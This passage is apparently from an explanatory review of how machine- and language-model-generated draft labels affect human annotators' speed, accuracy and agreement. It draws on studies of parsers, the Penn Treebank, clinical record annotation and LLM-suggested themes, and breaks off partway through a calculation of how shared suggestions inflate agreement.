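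Beck and colleagues attribute the fall in corrections to people saving themselves work. Another explanation is that having to type a correction makes people check their doubts. Someone who wrongly suspects a correct figure would search the table for a better one, find none, and accept the suggestion. This would explain why overcorrection fell, though probably not why undercorrection rose.

Which effect is larger depends on how accurate the drafts are. Suppose that a typing requirement reduces overcorrection by three points and increases undercorrection by three points. In a set of 1,000 drafts of which 900 are right, it would prevent 27 correct labels from being changed and leave 3 more of the machine's errors in place, so the dataset would be more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off by having one group of annotators judge the suggestions and another group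 correct the ones that the first group rejects.

Whether the first three suggested figures were right or wrong made no clear difference to how people treated the remaining seven. People may have checked each figure afresh, or they may not have noticed that the first three were wrong, since nobody told them. Ten screens are also too few to show what happens after an annotator has accepted hundreds of good drafts.

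The bonus had no clear effect either. It was small, and most participants could not expect to win it. But the low scores on the hardest screens suggest that many people did not know the answer, so a larger bonus would not have helped them there.

Participants' attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had completed a questionnaire about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views left more errors uncorrected and were less accurate. More sceptical participants wrongly changed more of the correct figures, but more than made up for this with the errors they caught. Their advantage depends on how many errors the draft contains, and here four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. If the draft had been 95% right, the sceptics' extra overcorrections could easily have cancelled that advantage. The researchers could not assign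 attitudes at random, so some other difference between the two groups may explain the result.

Response times would not have helped a supervisor find the errors. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and they took equally long whether their own answers were right or wrong.

Evidence on whether experience helps specialists is mixed. The twenty participants in the 2019 cell-grading experiment accepted raised grades regardless of their skill. The two who scored highest overall, a veterinary pathologist and a cytologist, became slightly less accurate when they worked from the draft, while most of the others improved. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), more experienced participants relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated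 the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on display.

In about 7% of cases, an expert changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. These experts had evidently been able to judge the image, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the error. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, because hurried experts moved closer to the AI's wrong estimate.

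### Errors of one parser and errors that parsers share

The errors left in a dataset also depend on which program wrote the draft. Berzak and colleagues studied this with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Their annotators were five MIT students with two months of training, who each annotated about 800 sentences and reviewed about as many during a larger project. The experiment used 360 sentences, or 6,979 words and punctuation marks, from essays by learners of English.

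For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned the five students different jobs. One annotated the sentence from scratch, and another corrected that annotation. Two others corrected parser drafts, one from the Turbo parser and one from the RBG parser. This produced three gold standards for the same sentences, one based on human annotation and two on parser output. The fifth student compared the three wherever they differed, without knowing where each version came from.

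The researchers then scored both parsers against each standard. Their main measure was the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words that the parser attaches to the right head (the word each one depends on) with the right relation. In "you need help", the draft correctly attaches "help" to "need" but gives the wrong relation, so "help" counts as an error. If the other two words are right, the score is 67%.

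| | Human-based standard | Corrected Turbo output | Corrected RBG output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo parser | 82.29 | 89.16 | 84.42 |
| RBG parser | 82.05 | 84.86 | 87.87 |

The parsers are practically tied when scored against the human-based standard. Each one scores best by a clear margin on the standard reviewers made from its own output, so a researcher's choice of draft could decide which parser appears better. The same pattern appeared when the students worked on versions of the sentences without the learners' grammatical mistakes.

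In the table, a parser scores on average 6.35 points higher against its own corrected output than against the human-based standard. It scores 2.47 points higher against the other parser's corrected output, even though the reviewers of that output never saw the first parser's draft, so this part of the gain must come from labels the two parsers share. The remaining 3.88 points go only to the parser that supplied the draft and reflect a bias toward it.

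A higher score may arise because the parser was right and the human-based standard wrong, so it does not prove that the corrected drafts are worse. The judges' choices help to settle which was right. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, and the human-based standard differed, judges preferred the human-based label in 74 to 85% of cases. When both parsers had proposed the approved label, judges preferred the human-based one in only 52% of cases for parts of speech, 58% for heads and 52% for relations. Of these three figures, only the one for heads differs significantly from an even split.

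However, the differences more often involved labels that both parsers had proposed. For relations, there were 415 such cases, compared with 217 in which the reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed. Judges preferred the human-based label in about 172 of the 217 and the parser's in about 45. In the 415, they split about 214 to 201. Nearly all the net loss of quality in the relations therefore came from errors that only one parser made, while most of the 415 were cases in which informed people could choose either label.

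Based on this result, Berzak and colleagues propose that annotators review a draft only where several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. This should remove most of the errors specific to one parser and still save time. It would not remove errors that the parsers share, and parsers trained on the same data are likely to share some. Both parsers in the experiment were trained on the same collection of annotated web text.

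Two people worked on every sentence of the human-based standard, but only one person worked on each parser's draft, so the judges' preference for the human-based standard may partly reflect the second person's work. The human-based standard was also a corrected draft, and its reviewers may have anchored on the first student's labels. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two parser-based standards, which each had a single reviewer. The evidence for tool-specific bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that parser drafts lower annotation quality.

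Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that individual annotators' work was no worse when they corrected a parser's draft than when they started from scratch. Four people analysed the grammar of Czech sentences in both ways. Without other aids, their labelled attachment scores were 94.5 from scratch and 95.0 with the draft, a difference within the margin of error. Each sentence had four versions, two of them made from drafts, and the people who had written the annotation guidelines settled every disagreement among the versions. An error missed only by the annotators correcting drafts would therefore have shown up as a disagreement.

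The parser was also more accurate than Berzak and colleagues' parsers, scoring about 91 on similar Czech text, although scores from different languages and labelling schemes are only roughly comparable. Both methods can be equally accurate and still leave different mistakes, because annotators who work from a draft may let some of the parser's errors through while making fewer of their own.

### Scattered and systematic errors

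Fort and Sagot compared the mistakes annotators made with and without a machine's draft. Two annotators assigned parts of speech to 50 newspaper sentences from scratch. Later they corrected drafts of the same sentences, half from a program with about 96% accuracy and half from one with about 82%. Working from scratch, the more experienced annotator made various kinds of mistakes. When correcting the better program's drafts, this annotator labelled four past participles as adjectives. The program often makes this mistake, but it was not among the ones the annotator had repeated when working from scratch.

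Four words out of 512 are weak evidence. The other annotator's results support the conclusion even less, because that annotator made the same mistake nine times without any draft. Still, the result is what one would expect if reviewers tend to overlook a program's habitual errors, and Berzak and colleagues' much larger experiment also found that the corrected labels varied with the parser that produced the draft.

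Systematic errors can do more harm than the same number of scattered ones. If an annotator carelessly mislabels a participle, the dataset will probably contain many others labeled correctly. But if a draft repeatedly labels a certain kind of participle as an adjective and reviewers don't correct it, a model trained on the data can learn the error as a consistent pattern. A second reviewer who starts from the same draft may also miss it.

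In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025) tried to keep one program's errors from reaching both annotators by usually giving them drafts of the same sentence from different programs. The two annotators, native speakers of an Alsatian dialect with master's degrees in linguistics, then discussed their labels and agreed on a final version. The drafts were fairly good for parts of speech and poor for grammatical relations, yet the annotators' individual labels matched the final version more closely for relations than for parts of speech. Bernhard and colleagues suspect that the annotators trusted the part-of-speech drafts too much because they seemed good enough, and checked the relations more carefully. The comparison is loose because the agreement coefficient differs between the two tasks.

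Annotators may still check a poor draft carelessly. Both of Fort and Sagot's annotators said they had concentrated more when they worked without a draft. The more experienced one was 98.1% accurate when annotating from scratch and 95.8% accurate when later correcting the weaker program's draft of the same sentences. Some of the errors this annotator left in the draft were so obvious that Fort and Sagot could explain them only as a lapse in concentration.

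## How much time pre-annotation saves and what it does to accuracy

Pre-annotation saves time if annotators can check and correct a draft faster than they can label from scratch. It improves accuracy if the corrected draft has fewer errors than the labels they would have made on their own. It can therefore save time and still make the labels worse.

### A break-even calculation

Let e be the draft's error rate. An annotator spends a review time r on every item and, on average, an additional fixing time f on each wrong one. If u is the undercorrection rate and o the overcorrection rate, then

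time per item = r + e × f

remaining error = e × u + (1 − e) × o

Suppose reviewing a pre-annotated item takes 20 seconds and fixing a wrong label takes another 40. Suppose also that annotators leave 40% of the wrong labels in place and make 2% of the correct ones wrong, and that when working from scratch they need 50 seconds per item and get 8% wrong.

| | Time per item | Labels wrong at the end |
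|---|---|---|
| Labelling from scratch | 50 s | 8% |
| Correcting a draft with 10% errors | 24 s | 5.8% |
| Correcting a draft with 30% errors | 32 s | 13.4% |

The draft with 30% errors saves more than a third of the time, but annotators would have produced more accurate labels without it. With these numbers, a draft starts to reduce accuracy once about 16% of its labels are wrong, but it still saves time until 75% are wrong. A project manager who measured only time would accept many drafts that reduce accuracy.

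Annotators also save some time by missing errors. The 40 seconds is an average over all wrong labels, including those that annotators miss and spend no time fixing. If they repair 60% of the errors, each repair takes about 67 seconds. Repairing every error in the worse draft would have taken 40 seconds per item instead of 32.

Pre-annotation can save enough time for a second review. For the draft with 10% errors, two reviews would take about 46 seconds per item, still less than labelling from scratch. If the second reviewer caught errors at the same rate as the first, 4.2% of the labels would remain wrong. This estimate is optimistic, because the errors left after one review are probably harder to notice.

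### Parts of speech and sentence structure

The Penn Treebank is a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English with grammatical labels. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes an experiment from the start of the project that compared tagging parts of speech by hand with correcting a program's tags. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand and then corrected the program's output on four others. They averaged 44 minutes per 1,000 words by hand and 20 minutes when correcting. When correcting, they also had a lower error rate (4.0%, compared with 5.4% by hand) and disagreed with each other less often.

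The program's tags differed from the reference tags on 9.6% of words. If the annotators changed no correct tags to wrong ones, they left about 42% of the program's errors uncorrected. (Elsewhere the paper gives the error rate of the corrected text as 5.4%, which would raise that share to 56%.) The program's tags still helped, because few enough of them were wrong to begin with.

To make the reference tags, Marcus and colleagues converted the existing tags of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English, to their own scheme and corrected them by hand. The program that produced the drafts had also learned to tag from the Brown Corpus, so a mistake in the corpus that survived the hand correction could reappear in a draft and count as correct. The procedure also favoured correcting drafts over tagging by hand, because the annotators had trained for 15 hours on correcting and only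 six on hand tagging, and they all did the hand tagging first.

The Czech experiment by Mikulová and colleagues had a more balanced design. Throughout the experiment, each of the four annotators labelled the sentence structure of some texts from scratch and corrected a parser's draft for others of similar length and complexity. Labelling from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average as correcting a draft, and accuracy was about the same. The annotators also agreed with each other more when they corrected drafts.

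Some texts came with other aids, such as automatic checks for broken rules or an existing analysis of the sentence's meaning. On these texts, the times in the paper add up to about 37 hours from scratch and 27 hours with drafts, a saving of 26%. This is less than the overall average suggests, partly because averaging each person's ratio counts fast and slow annotators equally.

For a planned corpus of two million words, Mikulová and colleagues estimated that one round of annotation would take 5,400 hours without aids and 3,400 hours with drafts and the other aids. They estimated that this would save at least about $21,000.

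Two of the four versions used to make the reference labels had started as parser drafts, so an error common to all four would have counted as correct. The result may also depend on the parser's accuracy, since Berzak and colleagues used less accurate parsers and found signs that drafts lowered quality.

### Clinical text

Hospitals remove names, dates and other identifying details from patient records before sharing them with researchers. To help automate this, Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues had two annotators mark these details in 2,100 Australian pathology reports (*The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, 2021). For the first 700 reports, one annotator worked from scratch and the other reviewed the annotations. For the next 700, both worked from scratch separately. For the last 700, one corrected a program's annotations and the other reviewed the corrections.

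| Hours spent on 700 reports | From scratch, then reviewed | Both from scratch | Draft corrected, then reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 24.65 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Second annotator | 4.5 | 19.55 | 7.2 |
| Both together | 8.25 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| Total | 37.4 | 55.2 | 27.75 |

The first annotator's time fell by more than half, but the second annotator spent longer reviewing corrected drafts than reviewing labels made from scratch. The total saving was therefore only 26% compared with the 700 reports that one person labelled and the other reviewed, though it was 50% compared with the reports that both people labelled separately. A published saving can depend heavily on which procedure the researchers compared against and which stages they timed.

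These totals leave out the work of adapting the program to Australian names and addresses, which Jonnagaddala and colleagues assumed to be minimal. Using the draft saved less than ten hours compared with the manual procedure that took less time, so ten hours of programming would have cancelled the benefit. On a much larger collection, the same work would be small compared with the time saved.

The researchers judged quality by comparing each annotator's labels with the final version, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed details and false marks. The average was 0.978 for reports labelled from scratch and reviewed, 0.966 for those that both annotators labelled from scratch, and 0.971 for those with a draft. But for all 700 reports with a draft, both annotators saw the program's draft or a corrected version of it. If the program missed a patient's name and neither annotator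 noticed, the final version would lack it too, and the score would not fall. This is a serious gap in the test, because the program had missed 15 to 18% of the details that the annotators marked.

The paper is also inconsistent about quality. In the abstract, it calls pre-annotation unreliable compared with labelling from scratch and reviewing, but in the discussion it reports little difference. Its low agreement figure for pre-annotated reports measures agreement between the program and each annotator, not between the two annotators, so it mostly reflects how much of the draft they had to change.

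In *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2013) tested pre-annotation on clinical trial announcements. According to Jonnagaddala and colleagues, drafts from dictionaries of medical terms saved a significant amount of time. They also cite two studies of removing identifying details from records. In the study of French records, drafts from a machine-learning system improved quality but didn't save time. In the study of English records, drafts made no significant difference to quality or time.

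The strongest clinical evidence comes from a randomised experiment on recording the side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can cause a patient's immune system to attack healthy organs. Clinical research staff record these side effects by reading doctors' notes. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 16 research coordinators and one nurse each reviewed ten notes by hand and ten with suggestions from a system built on a language model. The researchers randomly assigned which method each person used first and which notes they reviewed with each method. The median time per note was 428 seconds by hand and 242 seconds with suggestions, 43.5% less.

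Specialists had labelled the notes by hand, so the reference labels did not depend on the suggestions. For each note, participants graded the current severity of six possible side effects. They got all six grades right in 19.4% of notes by hand and 25.9% with suggestions, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Across individual grades, including those for past side effects, accuracy was 80.0% by hand and 84.3% with suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 14 participants whose accuracy on grades differed between the two methods, eight did better with suggestions and six did worse. The evidence of improvement was clearer for two other labels. Accuracy rose from 86% to 93% for whether the doctor blamed the cancer drug, and from 80% to 86% for how certain the doctor was.

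The suggestions may not account for all of the time saved. Participants working by hand used a spreadsheet, while those with suggestions used purpose-built software that highlighted the relevant passages in the note. The notes also came from a collection on which the system had performed well, scoring 0.92 for detecting current side effects. When the researchers ran it on new notes for three months, it scored between 0.72 and 0.79 for whether labels were present. Staff checking these less accurate suggestions might save less time or miss more errors. Gallifant and colleagues also found a large rise in agreement among participants, but say they cannot tell whether it reflects greater consistency or complacency.

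A weak comparison can exaggerate the saving, as in an earlier trial of the same system. Two coordinators who used it for three months took an average of 161 seconds per note, and the researchers compared this with an estimated 600 seconds without help, a 3.7-fold increase in speed. In the randomised experiment, where the researchers measured both times, the system made people about 1.8 times as fast. The two coordinators had more practice with the system, which may explain part of the difference.

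### Why the savings differ

Several recent studies report large time savings. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), people labelled opinions in text about 30% faster with a language model's suggestions, although the statistical test used only eight pairs of times. The paper also cites savings of 36% for X-ray images and 73% for spotting propaganda in tweets. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators needed about 50% more time to label emotions in text when the researchers removed the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, so the researchers had the annotators check the model's labels for the rest of the work. But the annotators could have agreed with each other and with the model on wrong labels, so the small drop in agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

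Poor drafts are one reason for smaller savings. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, studied a harder task: identifying the kind of situation a word evokes and the roles of the people and things in it. For example, "buy" evokes a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller and goods. Five annotators accepted only 7% of the program's drafts unchanged and deleted 20%. They took 13 minutes per sentence with drafts and 15 without, but they were slower with drafts in seven of the 12 documents. They did all the work from scratch first, so practice should have made them faster with the drafts.

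Belcavello and colleagues counted how many of the required parts annotators had marked. They did not use a gold standard, because they think a word can have more than one valid interpretation. Annotators marked 96% of the required parts when working from scratch and 91% when starting from the program's drafts, which themselves contained 34%. The program could not mark parts that a sentence only implies, and annotators working from its drafts may have overlooked some of these.

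Weak drafts can still save time. Mikulová and colleagues cite work on Chinese sentence structure in which a less accurate parser also made annotation significantly faster. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a draft can contain many errors before correcting them takes more time than the draft saves.

The time saved probably also depends on the task. A draft spares annotators from entering a label, but they still have to read the text and decide whether the label is right. Tagging a word's part of speech usually takes little thought, so not having to enter nine out of ten tags saves much of the work. Identifying the situation a word evokes takes more thought, which a draft may do little to reduce. Schroeder and colleagues found no time saving from language-model suggestions on passages open to several readings, although their assisted annotators also had to rate each suggestion.

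The time saved also varies between annotators. In the Czech experiment, one annotator spent about 4 hours on texts with drafts and 10.5 hours on similar texts without them. Another spent about 12 hours with drafts and 14 without. In a small study, the same tool could easily look excellent or almost useless depending on who took part. Mikulová and colleagues also cite research on Hindi sentence structure which suggests that correcting drafts works well when annotators have training and experience.

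The form of the draft can change the speed of correction even when the program stays the same. To annotate sentence structure, the Penn Treebank annotators used a parser that left a phrase unattached when it could not reliably determine where the phrase belonged. Annotators mostly had to join pieces together, which took less time than undoing wrong connections. After six weeks of practice, they could correct the parser's full output at about 475 words per hour. Displaying less detail sped them up by 100 to 200 words per hour, and letting them skip a grammatical distinction they found difficult added another 150 to 200.

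Experienced annotators later proofread more than a million words of the corrected structures at about 4,000 words per hour. At that speed they could find gross errors, but they did not have time to check, for example, whether every prepositional phrase was in the right place.

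## Language-model suggestions in tasks without one right answer

In subjective tasks, careful readers can defend several labels for the same item. A language model's suggestion is often one of them, so the annotator has little reason to reject it. An annotator who doubts that "Employers" fits the passage about Phipps can check only the passage and the codebook, and both leave some room for the label. In the emissions task of Beck and colleagues, by contrast, a participant who doubted a figure could look it up in the company's table.

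When a task has no single right answer, suggestions can change a dataset without adding any identifiable error. Suppose a theme is plainly present in 10 of 200 passages and arguably present in another 30. Annotators working without suggestions who label the 10 clear passages and a third of the arguable ones will find the theme in 20 passages. If a model suggests it for all 40 and they accept, the count doubles, although each label is defensible. The undercorrection rate cannot detect this change because none of the suggestions was wrong.

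Some of the ambiguity comes from the codebook rather than the text. In the New York codebook that Schroeder and colleagues used, the label "Reducing barriers" appears under a question about the positive roles of community organisations. But its definition covers any mention of a barrier to a person's health decisions, and its example is a speaker whose doctor didn't listen. One annotator might look for organisations that removed barriers, and another for people who faced them.

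Clearer rules can substantially improve agreement among annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same. For one task, they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, though they still disagreed about some texts.

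### Suggested themes in community conversations

Schroeder and colleagues preregistered their experiment. They used 200 passages from small-group conversations held in New York in 2022 and 200 from a series held in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election. The New York codebook had 20 labels and the Boston one had 41. The annotators were online crowdworkers, and each saw only one version of the display.

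For the New York passages, the researchers compared a control group with three groups who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options. They repeated the plain-text version twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and once with GPT-4's suggestions for the Boston passages, which had a separate control group.

The abstract of one version of the paper lists 410 annotators, while the abstract in the conference proceedings lists 350. The design called for each of seven groups to label 200 passages five times, which makes 7,000 annotations, or 20 passages for each of 350 people. The other 60 annotators may include people who did not finish, since the researchers reassigned some tasks.

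Schroeder and colleagues measured the influence of the suggestions by the share of them that annotators also chose. The share chosen by a majority of annotators rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%. The share chosen by all five annotators rose most when the software highlighted the suggestions in advance, from 8% to 38%. The measure ignores labels that annotators added on their own, so it cannot show whether they stopped looking for themes GPT-4 had not proposed.

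The researchers then scored GPT-4 as if the majority labels were a gold standard. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds ones that the standard lacks. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, but its average score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

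The change varied widely between labels:

| Label | GPT-4's F1 against unaided annotators | GPT-4's F1 against annotators who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mistrust or skepticism of the vaccine | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |

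A score of 0.20 is so low that GPT-4's labels may reflect a different definition of "Health education and support" from the one the unaided annotators used. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that annotators who see the model's labels move toward its definition. If so, those labels act like worked examples that are not in the codebook and affect what the label means throughout the dataset.

A researcher who counts themes could draw a different conclusion from the assisted labels. Annotators working without suggestions decided by majority that a speaker had based a health decision on data in only 4 of the 200 New York passages, making this the rarest of three personal motivations. Among annotators who saw suggestions as text, the count was 19, the same as for the wish to get back to normal. A health department planning a vaccination campaign might reasonably publish more statistics based on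 the second count, but not the first.

It is unclear how often GPT-4 suggested this theme. An appendix table gives 12 passages, which would mean that annotators applied the theme to at least seven passages where GPT-4 had not suggested it. But with 12 suggestions and 19 final labels, an ordinary F1 score could not exceed 0.77, and the paper reports 0.81. So at least one of these figures is probably wrong, or the researchers calculated the score in an unusual way.

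If the 15 additional passages could reasonably be labeled either way, neither 4 nor 19 is the true count. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range in such cases. The low end counts none of the ambiguous texts as having the theme, and the high end counts all of them. Here the range would be 2% to 9.5% of passages. A project that reported only the assisted count would present the top of that range as its finding.

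### Speed, confidence and understanding

Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would save time. Instead, annotators in the New York control group averaged 54 seconds per passage, while those with suggestions from GPT-4 averaged 78 or 79 seconds when the suggestions appeared as text and 66 when the software highlighted them. But the longer times include answering the extra question about the quality of the suggestions. If answering it took more than 12 seconds, annotators with highlighted suggestions labelled faster than the control group. The experiment therefore can't show whether suggestions speed up the labelling itself.

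In New York, annotators with suggestions reported understanding the task and the community better and being more confident in their answers. The Boston results were similar on most of these questions.

The researchers checked whether this confidence was misplaced by mixing in test passages with known answers. Annotators got about 12% of these wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. But the researchers had chosen passages on which nearly all annotators in an earlier exercise had agreed. Such passages can help identify annotators who aren't reading, but they are a poor test of judgment on ambiguous passages, where a suggestion could most easily change the answer.

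### Policy experts and a model's list of topics

Crowdworkers may follow suggestions because they know little about the subject. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four international policy experts analyse interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first identified the topics in the interviews. Two worked alone, while the other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts on which it had marked those topics.

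The two experts without suggestions found 14 and 21 topics and combined them into a list of 27. The two with suggestions found 14 and 12, mostly from GPT-4's list, and combined them into a list of 12. Most of their edits grouped or removed GPT-4's topics rather than adding new ones. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed. One of these five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it took up only about 6% of the first set of interviews.

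A missing topic is harder to notice than a doubtful one, because a reviewer has nothing on the screen to reject. This part of the study is only suggestive, though, because the two pairs were different people reading different transcripts.

The second part had a better design. Each expert assigned the 20 agreed topics to the paragraphs of two new transcripts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Each of the four transcripts was therefore labeled once with suggestions and once without, by different experts.

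Choi and colleagues report that average speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute with suggestions, an increase of 133%. They left out one expert because of interruptions. That expert worked at about 250 words per minute without suggestions and 208 with them. With all four experts included, the averages are 135 and 221, an increase of 64%. The suggestions probably did save time, but the study gives little idea of how much, because including one more expert cuts the estimated increase by about half.

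The experts' topics also moved toward GPT-4's. Their agreement with it, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It was higher with suggestions on all four transcripts, by 0.09 to 0.48. This consistency is better evidence than the extremely small p-value Choi and colleagues report, because their test treats every paragraph as a separate observation although only four people took part.

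The paper concludes that the experts anchored on the suggestions. The results show that the suggestions influenced them, but some of that influence may have been reasonable, since a draft can contain useful information. The experts thought aloud while they worked, and those with suggestions at first questioned GPT-4's broad labels but later grew more comfortable with them. They may have learned that the labels were adequate or stopped expecting more specific ones.

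### More agreement without a visible drift

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Eighteen volunteers divided videos, many from surveillance cameras, into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal. It is often unclear when an event such as a fight begins. Each video had six annotators, three of whom saw segments proposed by a program. The suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds and increased agreement.

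Gutiérrez and colleagues tested whether the suggestions had distorted the labels by comparing each annotator's labels with the consensus of all six. Annotators with and without suggestions matched the consensus about equally well, scoring 0.64 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers infer that the suggestions removed random differences without changing the meaning of the labels.

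But three of the six people whose labels formed each consensus had seen the suggestions. If the program moved all three in the same direction, it also moved the consensus, so their labels could still match the consensus closely. A better test would compare both groups with a consensus among other people who had not seen the suggestions.

The researchers also measured how visually similar the frames within each segment were, compared with those in other segments, using the same family of image models that had produced the suggestions. By this measure, segments from assisted annotators were more coherent in 25 of the 30 videos, which would be unsurprising if annotators had drifted toward the program's suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that using related models favours the assisted labels, and they treat the result as evidence of standardisation, not accuracy.

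### Could the model be right?

A shift toward the model would improve the data if the model read the texts better than the annotators did. This is a serious possibility in the New York experiment, where crowdworkers had to check every passage against 20 labels and could easily overlook one. An annotator who adds an overlooked label after the model suggests it has corrected an omission. *WhoSaidIt*, a 2026 paper on inferring people's characteristics from what they say, gives examples of such oversights. In one, a language model had applied the label "vegetarian" to the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but annotators had not.

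There is also evidence that crowdworkers are a poor standard for judging current models. Nakamura and colleagues had an average agreement of 0.61 with each other on the seven tasks where they agreed most. All the models except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. The 165 crowdworkers who labelled a selection of the same texts agreed with Nakamura and colleagues less than the models did. GPT-4's score of 0.47 in New York may therefore partly reflect careless or confused crowdworkers.

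But carelessness probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. In the same seven tasks, the models' agreement with one coder averaged about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed and 0.66 where they didn't. Crowdworkers also disagreed more on those texts. If people and models have trouble with the same texts, the texts or the rules are probably ambiguous.

Majority voting cannot settle who is right. It removes mistakes that annotators make independently, but annotators who see the same suggestion no longer judge independently. As in the earlier example of five annotators, the vote can then magnify their shift toward the suggestion, whether or not it is the better reading. A vote among unaided annotators avoids this problem but only identifies the most popular reading. If most of them misread "Reducing barriers" in the same way, that misreading will win the vote.

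One useful test would show different but equally plausible suggestions to randomly chosen groups. If each group followed its own suggestions, the shift could not be explained just by people recognising the best label when they saw it. Schroeder and colleagues came close to this test by using both GPT-4 and Llama, whose labels matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62. Each model scored 0.79 against the people who had seen its suggestions. Each group may have followed its own model, but a single set of labels could also match both models about that well by combining their shared labels with some from each. Other researchers could check this by comparing the two groups' labels directly, because Schroeder and colleagues released their data.

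This test would show how much the suggestions influence annotators, but not which reading is better. To judge that, someone who knows the subject has to compare the unaided label with the model's without knowing which is which, and be able to answer that both are acceptable. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) describes a blind procedure of this kind for hate speech, in which a human judge decides between conflicting labels from a person and a model.

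*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest comparison. Three trained coders and five language models applied 72 labels to messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. The coders agreed with each other much more than with the models, which would usually count against the models. But an education researcher who compared pairs of answers without knowing their source preferred the human answer in 265 cases and the model's in 250, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

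The result varied by model and by label. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of the decided cases, but GPT-4o in 40%. When people and models disagreed about whether a message concerned English language skills, the expert endorsed the label 61% of the time if a model had applied it and 30% if a person had. For teaching materials adapted to different ability levels, the figures were 27% for models and 86% for people. Suggestions could therefore improve annotation for one label in a codebook and worsen it for another. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) similarly found that experts rated models higher on easy sentences and human coders higher on complex ones.

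A single expert's preference is not a gold standard either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders. The same expert may also answer differently a second time. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) reports that one expert who returned to the same text divided it in much the same places but labeled the parts differently. Using several blind judges would show how often the choice between two labels depends on the judge.

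These newer studies compare independent labels, so they show how good current models' suggestions might be but not how strongly experts would follow them. Better models may well influence annotators more on ambiguous items, since annotators would find fewer suggestions they could clearly reject. Even if the suggestions were better on average, they could still make one defensible reading look like the only one.

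## Why annotators who share a suggestion agree more, and why the model scores better

Annotators who see the same suggestion tend to give the same label, and researchers usually treat agreement as a sign of good data. Agreement rose with suggestions in most of the experiments described so far that measured it. In the experiment on Czech sentence structure, agreement rose but accuracy hardly changed.

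Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that researchers rely on agreement because a new dataset has no answer key to check its labels against. They can instead check whether several people following the same written guidelines arrive at the same labels. If the labels are inconsistent, there is no reason to expect them to be correct, though consistent labels may still be wrong. According to Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, the basic assumption behind relying on agreement is that data are reliable if annotators demonstrably agree.

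Artstein requires annotators to work independently for their agreement to count as evidence. They should agree because they understand the guidelines the same way, not because they discussed particular cases. Showing both annotators the same suggestion breaks this condition even if they never speak, because it gives them a common source of mistakes.

### How copying raises agreement

A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and an annotator working alone is right with probability q = 0.8, whichever label is correct. Two such annotators, whose errors are independent, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

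q² + (1 − q)² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Some of this agreement is luck. Artstein illustrates the problem with a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 mention the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked a completely different set of 200 would still agree on 98% of the text. Cohen's kappa and similar coefficients therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

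With two equally common labels, people who guess agree half the time. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.36.

Now suppose both annotators see the same model suggestion, which is right with probability m = 0.8. Each annotator copies it with probability a = 0.5 and otherwise judges alone. The model's errors are independent of the annotators' own errors, and one annotator's decision to copy does not affect the other's.

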